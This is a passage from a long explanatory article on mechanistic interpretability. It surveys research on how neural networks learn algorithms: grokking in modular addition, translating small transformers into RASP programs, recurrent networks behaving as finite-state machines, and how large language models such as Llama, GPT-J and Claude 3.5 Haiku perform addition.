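- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped.

The jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had gradually built the method. During the long plateau, the network contained both a lookup table and a growing algorithm, and the lookup table's errors hid the algorithm.

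The delay is poor evidence that a network has found an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, the smooth fitting method that Wilson used to reproduce the random-label results. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, changing the overall size of the starting weights is enough to do either. The case for an algorithm in modular addition depends instead on the weights and the ablations.

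### One modulus, and a vote

The trigonometric method behaves like a program in that it is compact and applies the same steps to all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% left out of training. But a program for modular addition could take the modulus P as an input. The network, like the XOR tree for 8-bit parity, is built for one size of problem. It has exactly 113 number symbols and 113 possible answers, and the frequencies stored in its weights work only for modulus 113, so it can't compute 60 + 70 modulo 127.

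The same training procedure can be run for every modulus, much as one procedure can generate a uniform series of circuits, but it needs thousands of solved examples from each new table and doesn't always work. With the settings that succeeded for P = 113, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised for P = 53. No single network contains the general method, in which P is a variable. That method is the researchers' description of many networks.

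The network's method also resembles a vote more than a sequence of exact steps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with 512 hidden units trained modulo 23. Each unit contributes the correct score plus errors that depend on its frequency and on where its wave starts. A single unit is therefore close to a heuristic, but the sum over many units with evenly spread starting points is reliable because most of the errors cancel. They proved that, even in an ideally balanced network of this kind, two false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these would be at 3 and 1. The network still gets the answer right because the true peak is higher.

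The network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it uses. In He and colleagues' analysis, each unit starts with all the frequencies, and they grow at different rates. The one that starts out largest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Networks trained on the same table don't all combine the angles the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and named the method described above the Clock. They found another method, the Pizza, in transformers whose attention weights were held constant and so couldn't be used to multiply.

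The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 all give 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. The network then only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. Simple units can do that without multiplying the inputs. The resulting score is

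|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the method can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and this weakness produced errors at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Clock network with three circles reached 100%. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

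As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed attention from constant to normal, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers met a strict test for circular representations.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variants are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle,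 and the sum of the scores picks out the number in all the groups. The groups have no sharp boundaries, so the method works even when P is prime and has no smaller factors to use.

Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by at least a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of a million, 13 are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically.

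*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, re-examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The team found that the inputs to its hidden units had the same disc-shaped arrangement as in a Pizza network, and concluded that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice. This weakens the claim that the two kinds of network are unrelated, but they still behave differently when circles are removed. The common algorithm predicts how many frequencies a network will use, while the Pizza formula predicts which pairs the network will get wrong after an ablation. Whether a recovered algorithm is unique may therefore depend on how detailed the description has to be.

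These researchers all knew to look for waves, but Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, used a method that doesn't assume a form for the answer. He looked for a core, a small set of directions in a layer's activity that is enough for the task on its own and without which the network performs at chance. In three transformers trained modulo 53, he fitted a linear map to the change in the core when one input increased by 1. Around the time each network began to generalise, the map became a set of rotations, as the trigonometric account predicts. The three networks used the same kind of computation but with different frequencies.

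Researchers have found related structure in other systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and trigonometric identities in an image generator that does modular addition with pictures. Other work has found trigonometric features in large language models. Schiffman also found a one-dimensional core for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects in six language models, and reversing it switched the models' choice of verb. This signal is much simpler than an algorithm for addition, however.

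### What weight decay contributes

Storing more answers takes more weight, whereas the trigonometric method needs the same amount however many training pairs it covers. Weight decay penalises large weights, so with enough data the trigonometric method fits the same examples with a smaller penalty. Nanda and colleagues' results for different moduli fit this explanation. With 30% of the table and the same weight decay, the network never generalised for P = 53 (about 840 training pairs), generalised after a delay for P = 113 (3,800 pairs), and generalised at once for P = 401 (48,000 pairs). With stronger weight decay, it also generalised for P = 53. The number of pairs isn't the only factor, though, because the network only memorised when trained on 10% of the table for P = 401 (16,000 pairs).

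Barez and colleagues describe further evidence that circuits compete in this way. The theory predicted that a network that had grokked would return to memorising if it was trained further on too little data, and that a network near the tipping point would generalise only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay without replacing it, their networks did not grok. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked as a replacement, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Power and colleagues' best-known run had no weight decay, so it isn't necessary in every setting. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives. Even with it, their networks never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, despite seeing up to 95% of the table.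 These operations also have short formulas, so a short rule behind the data doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) shows how much generalisation depends on the settings. Manir and Rupa trained networks on 20% of the table modulo 97. With one design, four runs out of five generalised, after delays of between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised by 400,000. A four-layer network failed in all five runs, but a wider version with less weight decay and a higher learning rate succeeded in all five. Manir and Rupa blame excessive weight decay for the failures, but they changed three settings at once, so the cause is hard to isolate. The task was the same throughout, so one can't predict from the task alone whether a network will compute its answers or store them.

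A preference for small weights is also different from a preference for short descriptions. Weight decay helped Schiffman's networks replace their lookup tables with an algorithm, but then made that algorithm more redundant. When he kept training with weight decay after the networks had generalised, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and they used nearly all of the 26 available frequencies, although one would have been enough. When he switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. Weight decay in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights, so spreading a job across several frequencies reduces the penalty. If one frequency with weight 1 can do the job, the penalty is 1, but if two equally useful frequencies share it with weight 0.5 each, the penalty is only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

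### When more varied data favours a general method

Memorising can also replace a general method. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) demonstrated this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* with Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, so a table of 100 probabilities described it completely. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from K chains, then tested the transformers on new chains.

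A network can do this task in two ways. It can store the K tables, identify which chain produced the sequence so far, and use the table for that chain. Or it can count which states followed the current state earlier in the sequence and predict the next state from those counts. Counting requires no stored tables and works on any chain, but it needs a longer sequence to make good predictions.

When K was below a first threshold, the networks memorised the chains and failed on new ones. Above it, they abruptly learned to count, and Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit responsible. Its first attention layer records which state came before each position, and its second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. They explain the threshold as a race between the memorising and counting circuits. Above the threshold, the time counting takes to emerge doesn't depend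 on K.

Between the first threshold and a second, higher one, the networks learned the general method, counting, but later switched to memorising, the reverse of grokking. Halving the distance to the second threshold made the counting phase last about four times as long, and above that threshold it appeared to be permanent. Modular addition differs because the trigonometric method fits the training pairs as well as a table does, with smaller weights, whereas in the Markov task memorising gives better predictions on the training chains. Recognising a familiar chain takes fewer observations than estimating its probabilities from scratch.

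Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to the network's limited capacity, which they say prevents it from reliably storing and retrieving the individual chains beyond that point. If they are right, a network with more capacity might eventually memorise the same data from which a smaller one learns a general method.

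## Small transformers translated back into programs

The modular addition networks took inputs of only one size, so nobody could test them on longer ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tasks whose inputs vary in length, such as copying or sorting a list, and tried to translate the finished weights into short programs. This directly tests whether training produces a program in the strict sense of a single method that works at every length.

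### A programming language that mirrors the transformer

The target of the translation is a dialect of RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its main operations correspond to the parts of a transformer:

- **Select** gives a score to each pair of positions in the text, for example a high score if both hold the same symbol. In a transformer, attention heads compute such scores to determine which positions they read from.
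- **Aggregate** uses the scores to take a weighted average of the information at those positions, which is what an attention head passes on.
- **Element-wise operations** transform the information at each position separately, as the layers between attention heads do.

A RASP program has a fixed number of lines, and each line acts on all positions at once, so the same code can process 10 symbols or 100. The loop for parity instead takes one step per bit. A transformer has only as many steps as it has layers, unless it generates intermediate text.

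Lindner and colleagues had already translated in the other direction in 2023 with Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights that carry it out. Weights can therefore hold such programs, but Tracr's networks did not learn theirs through training. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will stay correct on longer ones. Later work found that transformers did tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that RASP-like languages can express. This is evidence about behaviour, however, and a network might generalise for some reason other than having learned such a program.

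### From weights to code

The translation first rewrites the transformer exactly as a program, then drastically simplifies that program. The main obstacle to exact rewriting is layer normalisation, which divides the numbers at each position by a measure of their spread. The divisor depends on everything that earlier components have added to the running total, so their contributions can't be written as separate terms. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor without noticeably changing the network's answers. They prove that if this holds exactly, any transformer of the GPT-2 design has a program in their dialect with identical outputs.

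The proof applies to any weights that meet the assumption, so the existence of this program is not evidence that the network learned an algorithm. The program is also unreadable. Every route information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable, so the number of lines grows exponentially with the number of layers. For networks trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, the program had 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four.

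The evidence comes from the second step, which removes lines by ablation. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates so that as few as possible stay open while the outputs stay close to the original network's. A closed gate passes on a constant, so it carries no information about the input. They count a translation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the shortened program gives the same answers as the network at every position that counted in training. Both letter-counting programs shrank to three lines.

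The surviving lines still contain tables of numbers. The method replaces these tables with ready-made operations such as "same symbol" or "one position back" where possible, but this worked for only 34% of the select operations and 19% of the element-wise ones. For the rest, a person has to use charts to work out what each line does.

### Counting letters, copying lists and matching brackets

The three-line program for the most frequent letter works as follows:

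1. Average the symbols at all positions so far, which gives each symbol's share of the text.
2. Use each letter's share as its score, and ignore the markers at the start and end of the string.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities.

With its two markers, "banana" is eight symbols long. The letter a gets a score of 3/8, n gets 2/8 and b gets 1/8, so the program outputs "a".

Another extracted program copies a list in which no number occurs twice, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. Its first attention operation records at each position which number came just before, so the position of 6 holds a record of 23. When the program has just written 23, its second operation finds the position with that record and retrieves the number there, 6. A special rule for the separator after the list retrieves the first number, and a constant bias toward the end marker stops the copying when there is nothing left to retrieve.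 Gibson and colleagues found nearly the same pair of operations in their Markov chain networks, and interpretability researchers call the pair an induction head. If 23 occurred twice in the list, the second operation would find two matches. This fits another result, in which a transformer trained to copy strings of just two repeating symbols got none of the longest strings right.

Huang and colleagues use copying to explain how a program differs from a circuit. The next number to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit traced on lists of four numbers would need a connection from each of the four positions, and lists of five would need another circuit. The program found in the trained weights replaces these connections with one line that applies to every position. This makes the program a uniform computation, whereas a separate circuit for each list length is non-uniform.

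In the nested-bracket task, at most four brackets may be open at once, but averaging gives each symbol's share of the text rather than its count. One open bracket is a tenth of a ten-symbol text and a hundredth of a hundred-symbol text. The extracted program corrects for length by comparing bracket shares with the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once in every text. It allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

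"Every length" has a limit in these experiments because the networks had room for a fixed number of positions. The copying task also used only 150 different numbers, so a list without repeats could contain at most 150. Programs that don't refer to positions, such as the letter counter, have no built-in limit, but on long enough inputs the difference between two shares will become too small for the computer's arithmetic.

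### Which networks could be translated

Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on lengths from 51 to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. For each one they tried many network sizes and training settings and kept the network that generalised best, along with some others for comparison. These five networks show the range of results:

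| Task | Correct up to length 50 | Lengths 51–100 | Lengths 101–150 | Translated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter, 1 layer | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.4% | Yes |
| Copying without repeats, 2 layers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying without repeats, 4 layers | 100.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% | No |
| Parity, 4 layers | 93.9% | 67.5% | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition, 4 layers | 50.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | No |

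At least one network generalised to longer inputs on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and the method translated a network for each of those eight. On the other three (parity, binary addition and copying with repeats), no network generalised and the translation failed. For the formal languages, the method translated nine of the 14 networks that generalised and none of the three that didn't.

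The two copying networks in the table had the same task and the same perfect score at training lengths, but a short program could be found in only one of them. Results also differed between two one-layer networks that were trained to count from one number to another and were identical except for the learning rate. One got 94.8% of the longest inputs right and was successfully translated, while the other got none right and its translation failed. When Huang and colleagues trained ten counting networks that differed only in their random seed, just one generalised.

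Part of this pattern may arise because networks that fail on long inputs behave erratically there. No short program will reproduce erratic answers, even if the network follows a simple method on short inputs. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, and required the program to match them only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be translated. For the other three, replacing the layer-normalisation divisor with a constant still changed the answers almost completely. Erratic behaviour therefore accounts for some of the failures, but some networks reach a near-perfect score by a method that doesn't reduce to a few lines of code, even on the inputs they get right.

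The five languages whose networks generalised but didn't translate are the main exceptions to the conjecture. All five networks depended on ordinary layer normalisation. One of the languages consists of brackets nested up to three deep. The method translated the networks for depths two, four and twelve into similar programs, so the most likely explanation is that it missed a program of the same kind for depth three. Another language contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory predicts that a closely related dialect of RASP can't express this rule. The network scored 100%, but Huang and colleagues note that they hadn't designed a test with especially hard strings, so the network may have been relying on a heuristic that the test didn't expose.

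The link between length generalisation and translation into a program is also looser when more networks are included per task. Across the eight algorithmic tasks with ten random seeds each, 56 of the 80 networks generalised and 56 could be translated, but the two groups differed. Three copying networks generalised without yielding a program, and at least three networks yielded a matching program without passing the 90% mark on the longest inputs. Length generalisation is a good sign of a short program but doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract one.

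### When the training data favour a shortcut

A neural network may be able to carry out a short algorithm and still learn something else. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the training data determine what the network learns. The task is to find which points in a graph, a set of points and the links between them, are joined by a path.

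The input is a square table A, with a 1 for each pair of linked points and for each point paired with itself. Multiplying A by itself counts the two-step routes between each pair of points, multiplying by A again counts the three-step routes, and so on. Two points are connected if their entry eventually becomes positive.

Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for points up to 3^L steps apart, and that no version with non-negative weights can handle every graph with longer distances. The 3 comes from attention, which multiplies three copies of the information it receives, two to compute the scores and one to supply the content. If each copy covers routes of up to d steps, the product covers routes of up to 3d steps. The model's input covers one step, so the first layer reaches three steps and the second reaches nine.

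They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The transformers got nearly every new random graph entirely right. Accuracy fell almost to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, or two separate groups of ten points in which every point is linked to every other. The ends of a ten-point chain are nine steps apart, so by the theory for the simplified design, two layers should have been enough.

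This happens because weights that treat all points alike, as those of the trained networks approximately did, split into two parts. One part combines information only along links and carries out the matrix multiplication. The other predicts that two points are connected if both have many links, regardless of where those links lead. This heuristic was often right on the training graphs, where a point had about 1.5 links on average. In the two fully linked groups, every point has nine links, so the heuristic also wrongly predicts that the 100 pairs of points in different groups are connected.

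Graphs with connected points more than 3^L steps apart strengthen the heuristic, because it can still get those pairs right when the multiplication can't reach them. Disconnected graphs weaken the heuristic, because it joins points that should stay apart. Ye and colleagues therefore removed every training graph with distances above the limit. In a one-layer simplified network, the algorithmic part then grew to make up nearly all of the weights. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on the filtered data did generalise to the chains and to the fully linked groups. Data that were too easy also caused problems, as one-layer networks can reach three steps but failed on longer chains when trained only on distances up to two.

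Like the modular addition networks, these transformers learned a compact circuit rather than a program, because they perform a fixed number of multiplications on graphs of one size.

### Recurrent networks and finite-state machines

Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time, so the number of steps grows with the length of the input. At each step they use the same weights to update a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward. The loop is therefore built into the design, and training only has to find the update that it repeats. Since the early 1990s, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers have described some of these networks as finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol just read. The machine for parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It switches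 between them when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on the parity of every string of up to 10 bits. It then computed the parity of strings up to 10,000 bits long, the longest they tried. To find out how this happened, they extracted the network's states after each pass through the training data.

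At first the network developed a separate state for every string, arranged in a branching tree, which amounts to a lookup table. Then states began to merge. For example, 01 and 10 have the same parity, so the correct answers are the same whatever bits follow, and one state can serve for both. All 103,460 pairs that merged were of this kind. Once enough states had merged, every further symbol led back to an existing state, and the error dropped simultaneously at all lengths. The final machine still had many redundant states, but a standard procedure for removing duplicates reduced it to the two-state machine.

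The explanation for the merging relies on smoothness. Suppose two strings have nearby hidden states and the same correct answer, but the network gets only one of them right. The output changes smoothly with the hidden state, so moving the state of the string it gets wrong towards the other state improves the answer. Gradient descent can therefore pull the two states together until they coincide. Smooth fitting between neighbours fails on parity when the neighbours are bit strings, but here it helps to build an exact algorithm because the neighbours are hidden states, which training can move. The theory doesn't need weight decay, which was important in modular addition.

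The network generalises only with enough data and small starting weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the two, accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from chance to 100% at a sharp boundary between memorising and generalising. Their theory describes only pairs of nearby states and leaves out the rest of training. It also fits transformers less well. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, they saw similar merging in the attention patterns but not clearly in the hidden states.

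A network that behaves as a finite-state machine can be turned into ordinary code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called MIPS that does this automatically. It groups the network's hidden states into clusters, interprets the clusters as bits or whole numbers, and searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the changes from one state to the next. In a network that added binary numbers, for example, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry digit. MIPS produced a fully correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

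Ordinary training produces a readable program less often than these figures suggest. Michaud and colleagues excluded any task that their networks did not learn with perfect accuracy. They also searched a range of 75 million possible designs for the smallest network that could do each task, which favoured compact solutions. Even so, MIPS failed on 30 tasks that the networks had learned perfectly.

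### More than one algorithm can pass the tests

An extracted program that matches a network might still misdescribe how the network works, because other algorithms might match it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three units each so that it was small enough to check every possible circuit inside it.

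They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to label its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activity. Even a single unit can fit more than one label. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs outputs 0 for 00, 1 for 01 or 10, and 2 for 11. It is an OR gate if we count any output above 0 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only outputs above 1. Both labels are valid unless later units rule one out.

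Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for activity that corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each correspondence by overwriting that activity and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate.

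Tests of this second kind need a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under what they consider reasonable assumptions, that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm. A sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm itself, so we learn nothing about the network from a perfect match. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but that restriction comes from an assumption about how networks store information, not from the definition of a match.

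How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, and that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics which posit different things but predict the same results. Similarly, if two programs agree on inputs of every length, we can predict how the network will generalise to longer inputs without knowing which of them it uses. We do need to know whether it uses a program or a lookup table, and these are hard to tell apart on XOR because there are only four possible inputs. Passing a test on thousands of strings, most of them longer than any in training, rules out the table.

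The second objection also applies less to this translation method than to a search for a map that makes a chosen algorithm fit. Huang and colleagues derive the program's variables from the network's weights and prove that the network's running total is a linear combination of those variables. Some freedom remains, because the method also trains replacement constants and refits some of the element-wise operations, and different pruning runs can keep different lines of the program. They repeated the pruning with different settings on 21 networks. For 10 networks, every successful run gave the same program, and for 17, each run's set of connections either contained the published set or was contained in it.

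Programs were also sometimes more stable than circuits. Ten letter-counting networks with different random seeds had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. But for copying strings in which each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs only once, Huang and colleagues found one program that stores combinations of three symbols in an element-wise operation and another that uses only select and aggregate. These networks themselves seem to differ, so the program extracted from one network may not describe another trained on the same task.

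In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) proposed a way to compare two networks without first identifying the algorithm in either. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour being studied. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the hidden activity of one should resemble the other's about as closely as it resembles its own variants' activity. They tried this on networks that detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each.

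Every variant was at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone couldn't distinguish the solutions, but the comparison could. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was high for networks with the same solution, with an average of 0.43 for different solutions based on sorting, and 0.01 for pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted. The comparison also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits. But making variants of a trained model requires already knowing which parts its behaviour doesn't depend on, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took that from the published circuits. If several circuits fit equally well, as they did for XOR, the comparison may depend on which one the researchers chose.

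## Addition in large language models

The transformers in the last two sections each learned one task, and researchers often tried many settings before they found a network with a compact solution. A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge and varied collection, of which sums are a tiny part, and nothing in this training specifically encourages a compact method for addition.

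Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, every whole number up to 999 is one token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. The model has to produce the answer, 158, as the next token in a single forward pass, without writing down any steps.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in two versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They tested all four basic operations without training the models further on arithmetic.

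To find which components matter, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They then measured how far the model's answer shifted from 158 towards 38. Only a few attention heads had a large effect, and each of them copied information about one number or the operator to the position of the equals sign. Most of the calculation happened in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between the attention layers. When the researchers kept only the circuit formed by these heads and MLPs and gave every other component its average activity, the circuit scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the intact model). The scale measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, not the share of problems it gets right.

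Next they examined the individual units, or neurons, in the later layers of the smaller Llama model. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high, and many of these responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron was active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a pattern in one of the two numbers, such as whether it was even, and often passed this information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly. Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules and counted a neuron as following one if the problems that activated the neuron most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

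A simplified example shows how such rules can single out an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose four rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds one point to every number it allows. The first rule is the one found in Llama, and the other three are invented:

| Rule | 148 | 155 | 158 | 160 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
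| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 155 and 165 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, gets four points, and no other number gets more than three. Removing any one range rule still leaves 158 with the most points, but removing the last-digit rule leaves the six numbers from 155 to 160 tied for the most.

The real model also had this kind of redundancy. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In a more demanding test, they worked out which rules should apply to a particular problem and switched off the neurons that followed them. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons that followed other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such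 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The rules therefore predict which neurons a given problem depends on.

This mechanism is neither a lookup table with one entry per neuron nor a reliable procedure. There are 501,501 additions in which both numbers and their sum lie between 0 and 1,000, far more than the 3,200 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. Some neurons also failed to respond to problems that their rule covers.

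Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it was first good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually, and switching off the relevant ones badly damaged accuracy at every stage. In modular addition, an algorithm replaced an earlier method late in training, but this did not happen in Pythia-6.9B.

### Numbers on a helix

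Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1-8B. They concluded that all three do use an algorithm, a form of the Clock method from modular addition.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" starts from the models' representations of numbers rather than from neurons. The activity for a number can be described as a point on a generalised helix, or corkscrew. One part of the helix grows steadily with the number, and the rest consists of four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nine values specify the point, one for size and a cosine and a sine for each circle.

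On this account, a model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

As in modular addition, several circles separate the answers better than one. The numbers 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the circle for 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle for 2. The numbers 85 and 95 coincide on the three shorter circles and are 36° apart on the circle for 100. If a model adds this way, noise should cause more errors of ten than errors of one.

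To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted activity for the right one. Inserting the model's real activity raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. Inserting only the values from the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, while a fit using powers of the number instead of waves raised it by up to 3.09. Removing the helix did roughly as much damage as removing all the activity at that point.

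In GPT-J, attention heads mainly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position in the text. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities from modular addition, but their evidence covers only the step's inputs and outputs.

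The helix also explains some models and tasks better than others. Llama 3.1-8B was the most accurate model, getting 98.0% of 10,000 sums right compared with 80.5% for GPT-J, but the helix for the sum had less influence on its answers. In GPT-J, the helix summarized the representations of numbers less well than a standard statistical summary of the same size when the task was whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 or a simple equation. The models' representations of numbers therefore probably contain more than the circles and line that make up the helix.

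### One sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a more readable substitute for some of the model's layers, which represents those layers' activity as features, much as sparse autoencoders did for InceptionV1. They then identified which features influenced which others.

The model computes the sum along two main paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

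The digit-pair feature is needed because a single unit can't recognise a sum directly from its two numbers. A unit adds a separate contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a unit for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must be above zero too, and the unit would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Units that each recognise a particular pair of digits avoid this problem, and later units can combine them.

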